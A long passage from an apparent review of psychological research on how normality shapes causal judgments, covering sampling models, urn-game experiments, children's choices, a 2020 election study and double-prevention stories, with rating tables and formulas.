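Icard and Knobe had designed the model to explain inflation, supersession and the absence of supersession in disjunctive structures, so its success with these was expected. Deflation was a better test because, as far as Icard and colleagues knew, nobody had considered it before. Kominsky and colleagues had asked only about Suzy in the motion detector story, and Icard and colleagues asked about Billy.

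Their first experiment used that story and three others with the same characters, about a collapsing bridge, information deleted from a network and a car that starts. Suzy always acted properly, while Billy either acted properly or broke a prescriptive norm, for example by stealing from a friend. Each participant read one version of one story and rated how far Billy caused the outcome. The second experiment used four new stories in which the factor being judged was either likely or unlikely. Icard and colleagues recruited 480 people for each experiment and excluded anyone who failed questions about the norm or the causal structure, leaving 426 in the first and 370 in the second.

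| Norm | Structure | Rating with violation | Rating without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. Violating either kind of norm raised the rating in conjunctive structures (by 2.24 and 1.00 points) and lowered it by a smaller amount in disjunctive ones (by 0.93 and 0.78). Within each experiment, the disjunctive decrease did not differ significantly between stories, so it is unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of the motion detector.

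The statistical experiment is a little weaker because it excluded 110 people for failing the comprehension questions, about twice as many as the other experiment. Of those who remained, 204 had read conjunctive stories and only 166 had read disjunctive ones. If Icard and colleagues assigned similar numbers of people to each type, the disjunctive stories were probably harder to follow.

The results support the model's predictions about whether ratings rise or fall, but not its exact scores. If Billy and Suzy both behave normally and have the same sampling propensity p, Billy's score is 1 − p(1 − p) in the conjunctive structure and p in the disjunctive one. The difference is (1 − p)², so the conjunctive score can never be lower. Yet when Billy broke no rule, participants rated him at 3.37 in the conjunctive stories and 4.18 in the disjunctive ones. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are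 therefore not simply the model's 0-to-1 scores rescaled. Icard and colleagues do not claim that they are, since they test only how a rating changes when a factor becomes more or less normal.

### The difficulty for blame accounts

Alicke's blame account and the responsibility view can both explain abnormal inflation, but deflation is much harder to explain with either. Billy breaks the same rule in both versions of the motion detector story, which gives people a reason to blame him in both. If blame raised causal ratings, his violation should raise his rating in both versions, or at worst leave it unchanged in one. Instead, it lowered his rating when either person alone was enough to set off the detector.

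Blame could explain why Billy gets a lower rating in the disjunctive version than in the conjunctive one, since he may seem less blameworthy when the detector would have gone off without him. This does not explain why he gets a lower rating when he breaks the rule than when he is allowed to be there, because a rule-breaker with a good excuse is no less blameworthy than someone who broke no rule.

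Blame may still have a separate effect. In the first experiment, inflation was weakest in the story with a good outcome, in which the car started. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result. They accept that several processes may shape these judgments, and claim only that theirs is an important one.

The deflation results also count against the idea that causes share a fixed amount of causation. In the disjunctive motion detector story, Billy's violation lowers his own causal rating but doesn't change Suzy's. If the total were fixed, her rating would rise as his fell.

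Icard and colleagues separate three claims that could be true or false independently: that causal judgments combine necessity and sufficiency, that people arrive at them by sampling, and that normality determines what they sample. The ratings bear most directly on the first claim and on the importance of normality. They don't show that people sample, which Icard and colleagues did not test.

### Ranking possibilities instead of sampling them

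Halpern and Hitchcock represent normality without probabilities. They rank possible situations from more to less normal, though some pairs may not be comparable, for instance when each involves a different kind of odd event. Showing that a factor was a cause requires a "witness", a possible situation that is at least as normal as what actually happened and in which changing the factor changes the outcome. People then favour the cause whose best witness is most normal.

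In the pen story, the witness for the professor is a situation in which the assistant takes a pen, the professor does not, and the receptionist can write down her message. The witness for the assistant is one in which the professor takes a pen and the assistant does not. Only the assistant is allowed to take pens, so the professor's witness is more normal, and people call the professor the cause. When a match starts a fire, the witness for oxygen is a situation in which someone strikes a match in air without oxygen. This situation is less normal than what actually happened, so oxygen does not count as a cause at all.

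This works well for conjunctive structures, but not for disjunctive ones. If either Billy or Suzy is enough to set off the detector, removing Billy changes nothing while Suzy is there. A witness for Billy therefore requires Suzy to be absent too, so it is an empty office, which is also the witness for Suzy. Two factors with the same witness get the same grade, however abnormal one of them is, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer the normal one.

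Halpern and Hitchcock intended their account to compare factors within one story, whereas the deflation experiments compare ratings of the same factor in different stories. Further assumptions could extend the account to such comparisons. But people also prefer the normal factor when they must choose between two in a single disjunctive case, as the adults in the following experiments did. The account as it stands predicts no preference in that case.

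### Children and the reversal

If the reversal between structures comes from imagining alternatives, it might depend on an ability that develops with age. Ozdemir and Walker (2025) tested this in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* with 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults. In an earlier study, five-year-olds blamed a hedgehog that took pens against the rules rather than a bear that was allowed to take them. But those children may have matched the naughty animal to the bad outcome, so Ozdemir and Walker used objects and avoided moral rules.

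In the first experiment, toy stars spin on top of a music box. Participants watched each star four times and learned that one always spins, one never spins, and one spins half the time. A big box plays only if both of its stars spin, and a small box plays if at least one does. In one test, the star that always spins and the star that spins half the time both spin, and the box plays. Participants then chose which star explained the music. The less reliable star is the abnormal cause, because people had less reason to expect it to spin.

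When the big box stays silent, the structure is disjunctive, because one star's failure is enough to prevent the music, whereas the small box's silence is conjunctive, because both stars had to fail. Ozdemir and Walker could therefore use the same boxes to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the box.

Adults behaved as the necessity–sufficiency model predicts. They chose the abnormal cause 78% of the time in conjunctive structures and the normal cause 79% of the time in disjunctive ones, and whether the box played or stayed silent made no significant difference. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the normal cause. All of them had correctly answered questions about how the boxes worked, so they were not confused about the structure. Because children might just have liked predictable causes, a second experiment replaced the fully reliable and fully unreliable stars with ones that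 spun three times in four or once in four. This time 30 of 32 children chose the normal cause. Adults again preferred the normal cause in disjunctive structures, but their 67% preference for the abnormal cause in conjunctive ones was not clearly above chance.

Ozdemir and Walker then made the mechanism visible. Fans push two grey balls towards a red ball, which rolls into a goal if enough force reaches it. When the red ball starts far away, it needs both grey balls (a conjunctive structure). When it starts close, it needs only one (a disjunctive structure). In disjunctive structures, 94% of children chose the normal cause. In conjunctive structures, 43% chose the abnormal one, which was no better than chance but far more than in the earlier experiments. The difference between the structures was statistically significant.

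Ozdemir and Walker suggest that children find it easier to imagine alternatives when they can see how one thing leads to another. This fits a counterfactual model, but Ozdemir and Walker did not measure what the children imagined. Children may instead have matched reliable objects with success and broken ones with failure, and done so less often when they could see the balls collide. Each experiment also had only 32 children, and across the three experiments about half first answered "both" and chose one only after a further prompt. The results still show that some children's choices depend on structure and statistical normality when nobody has done anything wrong, and that someone can understand how a causal system works without choosing causes as adults do.

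### When both factors are abnormal

The model also predicts that inflation should be stronger when the other factor violates a norm too. Its inventors had not planned this prediction. In the table of scores above, making C abnormal raises its conjunctive score by 0.08 when A is normal and by 0.72 when A is abnormal. This happens because A matters only in sufficiency tests. If A is normal, C usually passes those too, so the choice of test makes little difference. If A is abnormal, C usually fails them, so switching to necessity tests raises its score a lot. In general, the difference between the two amounts of inflation equals the change in P(C) multiplied by the change in P(A), here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It is always positive, but it can be very small when the propensities are less extreme.

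Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, used large samples to look for an interaction between two people's norm violations. In one story, a library has two copies of a new book. Sam and Brook each take one, and a third reader finds none left. Sam either checks out his copy or, barred from borrowing because of late fees, secretly takes it. Brook also does one or the other, which gives four versions. Across five such stories and 1,000 participants, breaking a rule raised a person's causal rating by 2.30 points when the other person had behaved properly and by 2.75 when the other person had also broken a rule.

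A second experiment, with 3,000 participants, varied whether parts were working properly. In one example of a malfunction, wires touched a battery when they should not. Inflation was 0.98 points when the other part was working properly and 1.55 when it was not. The interaction was statistically significant in both experiments, though more clearly in the second. It is much smaller than in the illustration with 0.1 and 0.9, but the model requires only that it exist.

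The finding also adds to the evidence against the idea that the total amount of causation is fixed. If it were fixed, Brook would lose whatever Sam gained by breaking a rule. Sam gains most when Brook has broken a rule too, so Brook should lose most then. But supersession was weaker for factors that were themselves abnormal, at 0.43 points compared with 0.88 in the first experiment.

Only the model gave Gill and colleagues reason to expect the interaction, so finding it is more impressive than another demonstration of inflation would have been. Other theories could still accommodate it. Two rival sampling models predict it for some propensities but not others, and Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking could produce it if one converted the ranks into suitable numbers. Blame accounts could explain it only if blame followed the same pattern, which Gill and colleagues did not test.

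It is unclear whether the interaction extends to statistical norms. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities of both factors directly, by drawing balls from urns. They replicated inflation, supersession and deflation. They also found that a factor in a disjunctive structure gets a higher rating as the other becomes more likely, whereas the necessity–sufficiency model predicts no change. Gill and colleagues reanalysed these data and found no sign of the interaction. They suggest that people who receive exact probabilities may treat the task as a mathematical puzzle instead of relying on intuition. Alternatively, the interaction may occur only with prescriptive norms, in which case sampling propensity would not combine the two kinds of norm as neatly as Icard and colleagues supposed.

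## Draws from urns: correlation across nearby possibilities

Stories about offices and libraries can show whether a causal rating rises or falls when somebody breaks a rule, but not how large the change should be. Nobody knows whether an instruction to stay away lowers the sampling propensity of Billy's arrival to 0.5 or to 0.05, and a sampling model gives different scores for each. Games of chance remove much of this uncertainty. If an urn holds one green ball and nine black ones, participants can see that a player draws green with probability 0.1. The rules of the game fix the causal structure, draws from separate urns are independent, and nobody is to blame for drawing a green ball. Such games can therefore test a model's quantitative predictions, but only for statistical norms.

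### One game with a hundred settings

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris and colleagues described a casino game in which Joe closes his eyes and takes one ball from each of two boxes. In the conjunctive version, he needs a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right one to win a dollar. In the disjunctive version, either ball is enough. Joe always drew both colours and won. A picture showed the share of green balls in the left box and blue balls in the right one. Each share ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of ten, giving 100 combinations. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. The conjunctive game had 999 participants and the disjunctive one 1,013. Most rated five combinations, so each combination received about 50 ratings per game.

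In the conjunctive game, the green ball's rating rose as green balls became rarer (abnormal inflation) and fell as blue balls became rarer (supersession). In the disjunctive game, it fell as green balls became rarer (abnormal deflation) and fell slightly as blue balls became more common, which Morris and colleagues call reverse supersession. Most of this last effect comes from games in which every ball in the right-hand box was blue. A summary table in their article reverses the blue balls' effects, but the text and the statistical tests support the directions given here.

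Ratings mostly changed steadily with the probabilities, except when one of the draws was certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trend in the conjunctive game implied a rating of 0.41 to 0.44 for a green ball that Joe was bound to draw, but the average was 0.27. When the blue ball was certain, the green ball's rating was 0.70, higher than the 0.53 to 0.55 implied by the trend. When blue was certain, green's rarity did not affect the rating, unless green was certain too. When green was certain, blue's rarity had little or no effect.

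This partly agrees with Cheng and Novick's finding that people do not count a factor as a cause if it is always present. But participants gave the certain green ball a low but nonzero rating, and in the disjunctive game they rated it highly.

### Effect size across imagined possibilities

In *When do we think that X caused Y?*, Quillien (2020) starts from the idea that causal judgment exists to find "portable" causes, which would still bring about the outcome if background conditions were different. A scientist who wants to know how strongly exercise affects heart rate compares many people and calculates an effect size. Someone judging a single forest fire has only one case, but can imagine others. In the counterfactual effect size model, these imagined cases take the place of the scientist's participants.

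The calculation uses the standard deviation, a measure of how much a variable varies. For a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the value is certain. The strength of C as a cause of E comes from four steps:

1. Sample a value for every cause and work out E. Repeat this many times, and calculate the standard deviations of C and E across all these possibilities.
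2. Give each possibility a twin, in which an intervention sets C to a freshly sampled value and the other causes stay as they were. Work out E again.
3. Wherever C differs between a possibility and its twin, divide the change in E by the change in C.
4. Average these results, then multiply by the standard deviation of C divided by that of E.

Suppose one imagined possibility has dry leaves but no lightning, so there is no fire. In its twin, lightning strikes and the forest burns. Lightning (C) and fire (E) have both gone from 0 to 1, so this pair counts as 1. If the leaves had been wet, lightning would not have started a fire, and the pair would have counted as 0.

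Quillien points out that a pair in which C goes from 1 to 0 tests whether C was necessary, and a pair in which it goes from 0 to 1 tests whether it was sufficient. The necessity–sufficiency model also includes both tests, but it holds the other cause at its actual value when testing necessity. In the effect size model, the background varies in the same way for both tests.

### The correlation form

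If E has no influence on C, and nothing else influences both, the score simplifies to the correlation between C and E across the imagined possibilities. This condition holds in all the urn games.

Take a conjunctive structure in which C occurs with probability p and A, independently, with probability q. The outcome then occurs with probability pq. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Since E never occurs without C, the covariance is

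pq − p × pq = pq(1 − p).

The standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) for C and √(pq(1 − pq)) for E. Dividing gives

pq(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p) × pq(1 − pq)) = √(q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)).

For a rare cause with p = 0.1 and a common partner with q = 0.9, the score is √(0.81/0.91), or 0.94. For the common cause, p and q swap, giving √(0.01/0.91), or 0.10. The same steps for a disjunctive structure give √(p(1 − q)/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))), so the rare cause scores 0.10 and the common one 0.94.

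| P(C) | P(A) | C, conjunctive | C, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

This table shows all four effects in Joe's game. Making C rare raises its conjunctive score and lowers its disjunctive one. Making A rare lowers C's conjunctive score and raises its disjunctive one (reverse supersession).

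The average in step 4, before the multiplication, is q in the conjunctive case, because changing C changes E only when A is present. This average is the older measure ΔP, which predicts no inflation. The rarity of C matters only because it affects the standard deviations. Most of the variation in E comes from C when C is rare, and from A when C nearly always occurs.

The formula also explains much of what happens when p or q is 1. If q = 1, the conjunctive score is 1 for every p below 1, so there is no inflation. If p = 1, C does not vary, so it cannot be correlated with anything. If we set its score to zero, there is no supersession either. The score falls steeply as p approaches 1. With q = 0.5, it drops from 0.41 to 0.30 as p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and then to zero at p = 1. The necessity–sufficiency formula also predicts no inflation when q = 1, but it predicts the strongest supersession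 when p = 1, where participants showed almost none.

Across the 100 conjunctive settings, Quillien found that the effect size model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the necessity–sufficiency model. In the disjunctive game, the necessity–sufficiency model did better, at 0.64 compared with 0.47. This is probably because the effect size model gives the blue balls a lot of weight in that game, while the necessity–sufficiency model gives them none, which is closer to how participants judged, since the blue balls mattered only a little to them. In a variant of the effect size model, a cause's score depends on how it compares with the other cause's score. This variant reached 0.89 in the conjunctive game, higher than the necessity–sufficiency model, and matched that model's 0.64 in the disjunctive game.

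Gill and colleagues found that inflation is stronger when the other factor is also abnormal, an interaction the effect size model does not always predict. In the table, making C rare adds 0.25 to its conjunctive score when A is common but only 0.20 when A is rare. With propensities of 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the model does predict the interaction, since the increase is 0.22 when A is common and 0.28 when A is rare. So those experiments are evidence against the effect size model only if breaking a rule greatly lowers a sampling propensity, and nobody has measured how much it does.

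Quillien acknowledges that the model is not a complete theory of causal judgment, because it takes too little account of what actually happened. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock got there first, but Billy's throw still gets a positive score because in some imagined possibilities Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Quillien and Lucas treat this as a separate problem. They assume people have already worked out which factors contributed, and apply the model only to those.

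### The stability parameter

The 2020 model fails to account for the actual events in another way, which is easier to repair. In Quillien and Lucas's example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes. One box has one green ball in ten, the other has four blue balls in ten, and the rest are black. She gets green and blue, and wins. If people sampled only from the original probabilities, Alice would draw two black balls in more than half of the possibilities they imagined. That would be an odd way to think about how her round might have gone differently, because it ignores what she actually drew.

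The repair comes from research on "what if" questions. *A unified theory of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp, 2012) introduced a stability parameter, s, the probability that a person imagining an alternative keeps a variable's actual value. Otherwise, the person samples a value from the variable's prior, its probability before anything happened. This happens separately for each variable that has no causes within the model. The equations determine the rest, such as whether Alice wins.

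An event that occurred and had prior probability p therefore has a sampling propensity of s + (1 − s)p. If the event did not occur, its propensity is (1 − s)p. With s = 0.5, Alice's green ball has a propensity of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Had she drawn black, the propensity of green would have been 0.05. When s is 0, people ignore what happened and sample from the prior probabilities, and when s is 1, every sample matches what happened.

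Lucas and Kemp had evidence for values of s between 0 and 1. In an experiment by Sloman and Lagnado, participants learned that A usually causes B and B usually causes C, and that A and C had both happened. They tended to judge that A would still have happened if someone had prevented B. A model with s = 0 cannot explain this, because it uses only how often A happens in general, not the fact that A happened. In experiments by Rips, people reasoned about machines whose components ran 5% or 95% of the time, and their answers depended on these frequencies. In a model with s = 1, the frequencies would have no effect. A value of 0.77 best fitted Rips's data.

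Joe's game cannot show whether people copy actual values when they select causes, because the rarer cause scores higher either way. With s = 0.5, the conjunctive scores for causes with priors of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.95 and 0.24, instead of 0.94 and 0.10. When two causes have both occurred, copying raises both propensities but leaves the rarer cause's propensity lower, and in a conjunctive structure the cause with the lower propensity always has the higher score.

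Quillien and Lucas ran into this limit when they reanalysed nine datasets from earlier studies, including Joe's game and several studies of blame within teams. The effect size model with copying fitted all of them well, but so did the necessity–sufficiency model, and the effect size model with s = 0 still fitted reasonably well. To tell the models apart, they needed games with more than two causes.

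### Four urns and no necessary draw

In their first three studies, participants played ten rounds of an urn game to get used to its rules and probabilities. They then saw another player win a round, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that he won because he drew a coloured ball from a particular urn.

Study 1 had four urns with ten balls each. Two urns held one coloured ball, and the other two held nine. A player needed at least three coloured balls to win, and the player in the example drew four. No single draw was necessary, because any three of the four would have been enough to win.

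The two models make opposite predictions about this case. In the necessity–sufficiency model, inflation comes from the necessity test, which no draw passes here. Only the sufficiency test remains, and it carries more weight for common events, so the model predicts higher ratings for draws from the common urns. In the effect size model, a draw does not have to be necessary in the actual round. Most imagined rounds sampled from the priors have coloured balls from both common urns and black balls from both rare ones, which leaves the player one short, so a coloured ball from a rare urn would win the game. With s = 0, changing a rare draw changes the result in 75% of imagined rounds, compared with 16% for a common draw. The rare draws keep their advantage at every value of s that Quillien and Lucas tried.

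Participants rated the rare draws 6.45 on average and the common ones 5.35. This is abnormal inflation without necessity, which the necessity–sufficiency model does not allow. The result comes from only 37 people, though the difference was clearly significant. On its own, it could also reflect a simple habit of choosing whatever is rare, but that habit would not explain why people choose common causes in disjunctive structures. Study 2 provided a more direct test.

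### Changing only what happened

Study 2 used three urns of 20 balls each, which held one, ten and 19 coloured balls. The player drew one ball from each urn and needed at least two coloured balls to win. In Study 2a, he drew three coloured balls. In Study 2b, which used the same urns, rules and practice rounds, he drew a black ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls and coloured balls from the other two, so he still won. The analysis covers 275 participants in Study 2a and 267 in Study 2b. The model's scores in the table are correlations calculated with s = 0.73.

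| Draw | Rating, 2a | Score, 2a | Rating, 2b | Score, 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare urn (5% coloured) | 5.67 | 0.33 | 7.44 | 0.66 |
| Middling urn (50%) | 6.57 | 0.46 | 6.42 | 0.47 |
| Common urn (95%) | 5.20 | 0.19 | black ball | – |

In Study 2a, the middling draw got the highest rating, so people don't simply prefer rare events or common ones. In many imagined rounds, the common urn yields a coloured ball and the rare urn a black one. The player then has one point, and the middling urn decides the game. The necessity–sufficiency model predicts the highest rating for the common draw, which actually got the lowest.

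In Study 2b, the rare draw had the highest rating. The common urn was unlikely to yield a black ball, but it did, and with s = 0.73 most imagined rounds keep that result. In those rounds the player needs coloured balls from both of the other urns, so the game is in effect conjunctive, and the rarer of the two necessary draws correlates more closely with winning. With s = 0, the model gives the same scores in both versions, with the middling urn scoring well above the others, because its inputs are the same.

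The reversal also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that participants learned from their practice rounds which urn usually decided the game, and then named that urn without imagining anything. Participants had the same practice in both versions but gave different answers. For the same reason, they can't just have been relying on a view of the game they had formed before they saw the result.

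The average ratings correlated at 0.99 with the effect size model, 0.67 with the necessity–sufficiency model and 0.25 with the version that leaves out what happened. These correlations are based on only five averages, but the models ranked in the same order when compared on individual ratings. The results also don't seem to depend on participants' skill with probability. Nearly a third of participants in Study 2a gave at least one wrong answer when asked how many coloured balls to expect in 20 draws from each urn, but excluding them barely changed the averages.

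### A better result for necessity and sufficiency

Study 3 had 545 participants and combined the two kinds of structure. In one urn, 19 of the 20 balls were orange. In a second, 90% of the balls were purple, and in a third, only 5% were. To win, a player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball. Some participants saw the player draw a coloured ball from every urn. The others saw the player draw a black ball from the mostly purple urn.

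| Draw | Rating, three coloured balls | Score | Rating, two coloured balls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (95%) | 7.44 | 0.81 | 6.95 | 0.23 |
| Common purple (90%) | 6.17 | 0.29 | black ball | – |
| Rare purple (5%) | 4.11 | 0.08 | 7.57 | 0.81 |

With three coloured balls, participants rated the orange draw highest. The player had one more purple ball than he needed, so in possibilities close to the actual round he nearly always has at least one, and winning depends on the orange ball. With two coloured balls, participants rated the rare purple draw highest, because nearby possibilities often lack the other purple ball. A model with s = 0 gets both results wrong. It ranks the common purple draw highest with three coloured balls, and the orange draw above the rare purple one with two.

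Study 3 is therefore good evidence that people imagine alternatives close to what happened. It is weaker evidence for the effect size model, whose scores correlated at 0.80 with the average ratings, compared with 0.98 for the necessity–sufficiency model. When Quillien and Lucas compared the models on individual ratings, the necessity–sufficiency model fit better by a negligible amount.

Both models rank the draws correctly within each version of the game, but they differ in how they rank draws across versions. Participants rated the orange ball 6.95 when the player had one purple ball, higher than the 6.17 they gave the common purple ball when he had two. The effect size model reverses this order, giving the orange ball 0.23 and the common purple ball 0.29. The necessity–sufficiency model gets the order right because the player would have lost without the orange ball in the first case, but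 would still have won without the common purple ball in the second.

Quillien and Lucas argue that people don't need to work out necessity and sufficiency separately, because a single correlation, measured across possibilities that are both likely and close to what happened, reflects both. If a factor was necessary, the outcome disappears along with it in possibilities close to the actual one, so the correlation is high. If the factor would have been sufficient against most likely backgrounds, that also raises the correlation. In the orange ball case, however, necessity seems to have counted for more than the correlation allows. Quillien and Lucas accept that this result may justify developing a modified necessity–sufficiency model. They also tested only one pair of definitions for necessity and sufficiency, which Icard and colleagues had offered as suggestions.

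The urn studies favour the effect size model, mainly because in Study 2a the rival model ranked highest the draw that participants judged least causal. The evidence for copying actual values is stronger, since both Study 2 and Study 3 produced reversals that the version with s = 0 cannot explain.

### How people copy, and how much

The effect size model had its best average fit across Studies 2 and 3 and a further study with pinball-like flippers when s = 0.73. At this value, an event that happened has a sampling propensity of at least 0.73, however unlikely it was beforehand, so many of the imagined possibilities are identical to the actual one. For the necessity–sufficiency model, the best value was only 0.15, perhaps because its necessity test already starts from what happened.

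It matters that people copy each variable separately. In the model that reproduced people's ratings, a single imagined round can keep one actual draw and replace another. Quillien and Lucas also tried a model in which an imagined round either copies the whole actual round or samples every draw afresh, and one that samples from the priors and discards any possibility that differs from the actual round more than it needs to. Both favour possibilities that are likely and close to reality, but neither reproduced the ratings.

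Estimates of the stability parameter s vary across experiments, which makes the value of 0.73 less convincing. It is close to the 0.77 from Rips's data, but Lucas and Kemp's own later experiments gave 0.53, and *Plural Causes* reports a still wider range. Its first experiment repeated the game from Study 2a with 356 participants, who again rated the middling draw highest and did not clearly rate the other two differently. The best value of s there was 0.89. In a second experiment, with four urns and a more complicated rule, it was 0.21. Both estimates were also fitted to ratings for combinations of draws, such as "boxes A and B", so they are not directly comparable with 0.73. Even so, s seems to vary with the task rather than being a fixed feature of human thought.

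These results also don't show that people imagine long series of rounds. Quillien and Lucas simulated 500,000 rounds to calculate the effect size model's scores in each study, and they describe sampling as a convenient way to state the theory. They leave open how people could reach similar answers from the few possibilities they can realistically consider.

### The 2020 presidential election

Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, applied the effect size model to an event less tidy than an urn game, the 2020 American presidential election. Late that November, 207 participants looked at a map of the results and rated, for each state Joe Biden had won, how much they agreed that he won the presidency because he won that state.

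Quillien and Barlev calculated the model's scores using simulated elections from two published forecasts. Just before the vote, FiveThirtyEight had simulated 40,000 possible results and *The Economist* had simulated 80,000. In simulations where Biden does well in one state, he usually does well in others, so a simple correlation would have given that state credit for the other states' votes. Quillien and Barlev therefore used the full procedure with twins. They changed the winner of one state, left every other state alone, and checked whether the presidency changed hands.

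The resulting scores accurately predicted which states people saw as more or less responsible for Biden's victory, which suggests that the model applies beyond games with two or three causes. The result is weaker evidence about what people imagine, because the model used forecasts in place of the participants' own expectations. Quillien and Barlev also excluded people who had not followed the election closely or who knew little about American politics, so the remaining participants were probably those whose expectations were closest to the forecasts. Quillien and Lucas later found that a wide range of values of s fitted these ratings, so the election does not help to settle its value.

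## A spilled bottle and the hormones of mice: tests on harder structures

In the urn games and the election, every cause contributed directly to the outcome, and people knew everything that had happened. Everyday causes are often less direct. One event may matter only because it stopped another, or it may act through several steps, some of them hidden. The sampling models can fail in more ways on such cases.

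### The bottle that nobody caught

Suppose Mike knocks into a bottle in a crowded bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter bumps into him, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill. The bottle would not have spilled without both Mike and Peter. If people judged causes only by whether the outcome depended on them, they should rate the two men equally, but they usually rate Mike higher. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people also have a productive notion of causation, in which a cause passes force or energy on to its effect, as Mike did when he knocked the bottle that Peter never touched.

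Sampling models can explain the preference without a second notion of causation. Peter makes a difference only when Jack would otherwise catch the bottle, so if people seldom imagine Jack catching it, Peter seldom matters. Let m, j and p be the sampling propensities of Mike's knock, Jack's catch and Peter's interference. The effect size model scores a cause by how strongly the outcome varies with it across imagined possibilities. In this model, the average effect of Mike's knock is 1 − j(1 − p), because a knocked bottle spills unless Jack tries to catch it and Peter doesn't interfere. The average effect of Peter's interference is mj, because it matters only if Mike knocks the bottle and Jack would otherwise catch it. With m = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the full scores are as follows.

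| Propensity of Jack's catch | Mike's score | Peter's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The necessity–sufficiency procedure described earlier also lowers Mike's score from 0.94 to 0.42 as the catch becomes more normal, but leaves Peter's at 0.96. Both models therefore predict that Mike's advantage over Peter depends on how normal it was for Jack to catch the bottle.

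O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025), in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, tested this with 626 participants. In one version of the story, Jack is a skilled juggler who can easily reach the bottle. In another, he is slow and can barely reach it. In both, Mike's knock is an accident that "happens all the time", and Peter pushes Jack on purpose. In a third version, everything is ordinary, and Peter bumps Jack by accident. Each participant rated either Mike's knock or Peter's interference on a scale from 0 to 1.

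| Version | Mike | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ordinary | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Deliberate push, difficult catch | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Deliberate push, easy catch | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Making the catch easy reduced Mike's lead from 0.27 to 0.09. The statistical evidence for this change was strong, although Mike stayed ahead.

The result is hard for production theories to explain because Jack exerted no force on the bottle. Defenders of these theories could explain many earlier findings by saying that an abnormal event draws attention to the force it exerted, but that explanation doesn't work here. The story also changes Jack's ability along with the normality of his catch, so readers of the difficult version may have suspected that he would have dropped the bottle anyway. That suspicion is still about what would otherwise have happened, so it doesn't help production theories, but it need not involve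 normality.

The models' fit to these ratings is less informative because nobody had measured how normal the events seemed. O'Neill and colleagues instead estimated the sampling propensities from the ratings themselves, using four adjustable parameters to fit four average ratings. Some of the estimates are odd. The necessity–sufficiency model fitted best with a propensity of 0.40 for Mike's everyday knock and 0.60 for Peter's deliberate push, though the story presents the knock as more normal. It also gave Jack's catch almost the same propensity whether it was easy (0.96) or difficult (0.93). The effect size model's estimates for the catch, 0.95 and 0.74, are more believable, and it predicted the ratings slightly better. But its estimate for the push was 0.91, which is implausibly high for deliberately shoving someone in a bar.

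A second experiment had 2,086 participants and five new stories. In one, paperwork always makes James tired. He orders a coffee to stay awake, but a bad-tempered barista secretly gives him decaf, and he is tired all afternoon. Depending on the version, James drinks coffee after lunch every day or almost never. Across the five stories, when the possible preventer was normal, like the daily coffee, participants gave an average rating of 0.82 to the event that blocked it and 0.67 to the original cause. When the possible preventer was abnormal, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73.

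These averages fit the prediction, but the evidence for the shift was only moderate despite the large sample, because the results varied so much between stories. The shift was clear in the stories about allergies, coffee and sunscreen, less clear in one about heartworm, and weak in one about lactose. O'Neill and colleagues also expected, based on the models, that people would generally favour the original cause when the possible preventer was abnormal. Participants strongly favoured the original cause in the allergies story, had no preference in the sunscreen story, and strongly favoured the blocking event in the lactose story.

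O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the events may have seemed more normal in some stories than in others. The models did not predict the differences between stories, but they could accommodate them when the researchers let the propensities vary by story. The effect size model's predictions then correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings, and the necessity–sufficiency model's at 0.84. However, this took at least 20 adjustable numbers for 20 averages, which the researchers acknowledge probably inflated the fit.

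### A flipper that the ball never reached

Quillien and Lucas tested a similar prediction in their fourth study, with probabilities they set themselves. Participants watched videos of a game like pinball, in which three flippers swing back and forth and then stop. A ball drops onto the top flipper, which sends it left or right to one of two lower flippers. The lower flipper sends it into a bucket, which wins the game, or off the screen. After each winning round, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player won because the top flipper sent the ball the way it did.

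Suppose the ball goes right and the player wins. The left flipper never touches the ball, but its position determines what would have happened if the ball had gone left. In the effect size model, the average effect of the top flipper is therefore the right flipper's propensity to point at its bucket minus the left flipper's. The right flipper had an even chance of pointing at its bucket. The average effects below assume that people copy each flipper's actual position with probability 0.73, the value of the stability parameter that fitted best across the new studies.

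| Left flipper's habit | Stopped pointing away | Stopped pointing at its bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Points at its bucket 10% of the time | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Points at its bucket 90% of the time | 0.62 | −0.11 |

Where the left flipper stopped should matter a lot, and where it usually stops should matter somewhat less. If people ignored what actually happened, the average effect would be 0.4 in the first row and −0.4 in the second, wherever the flipper stopped.

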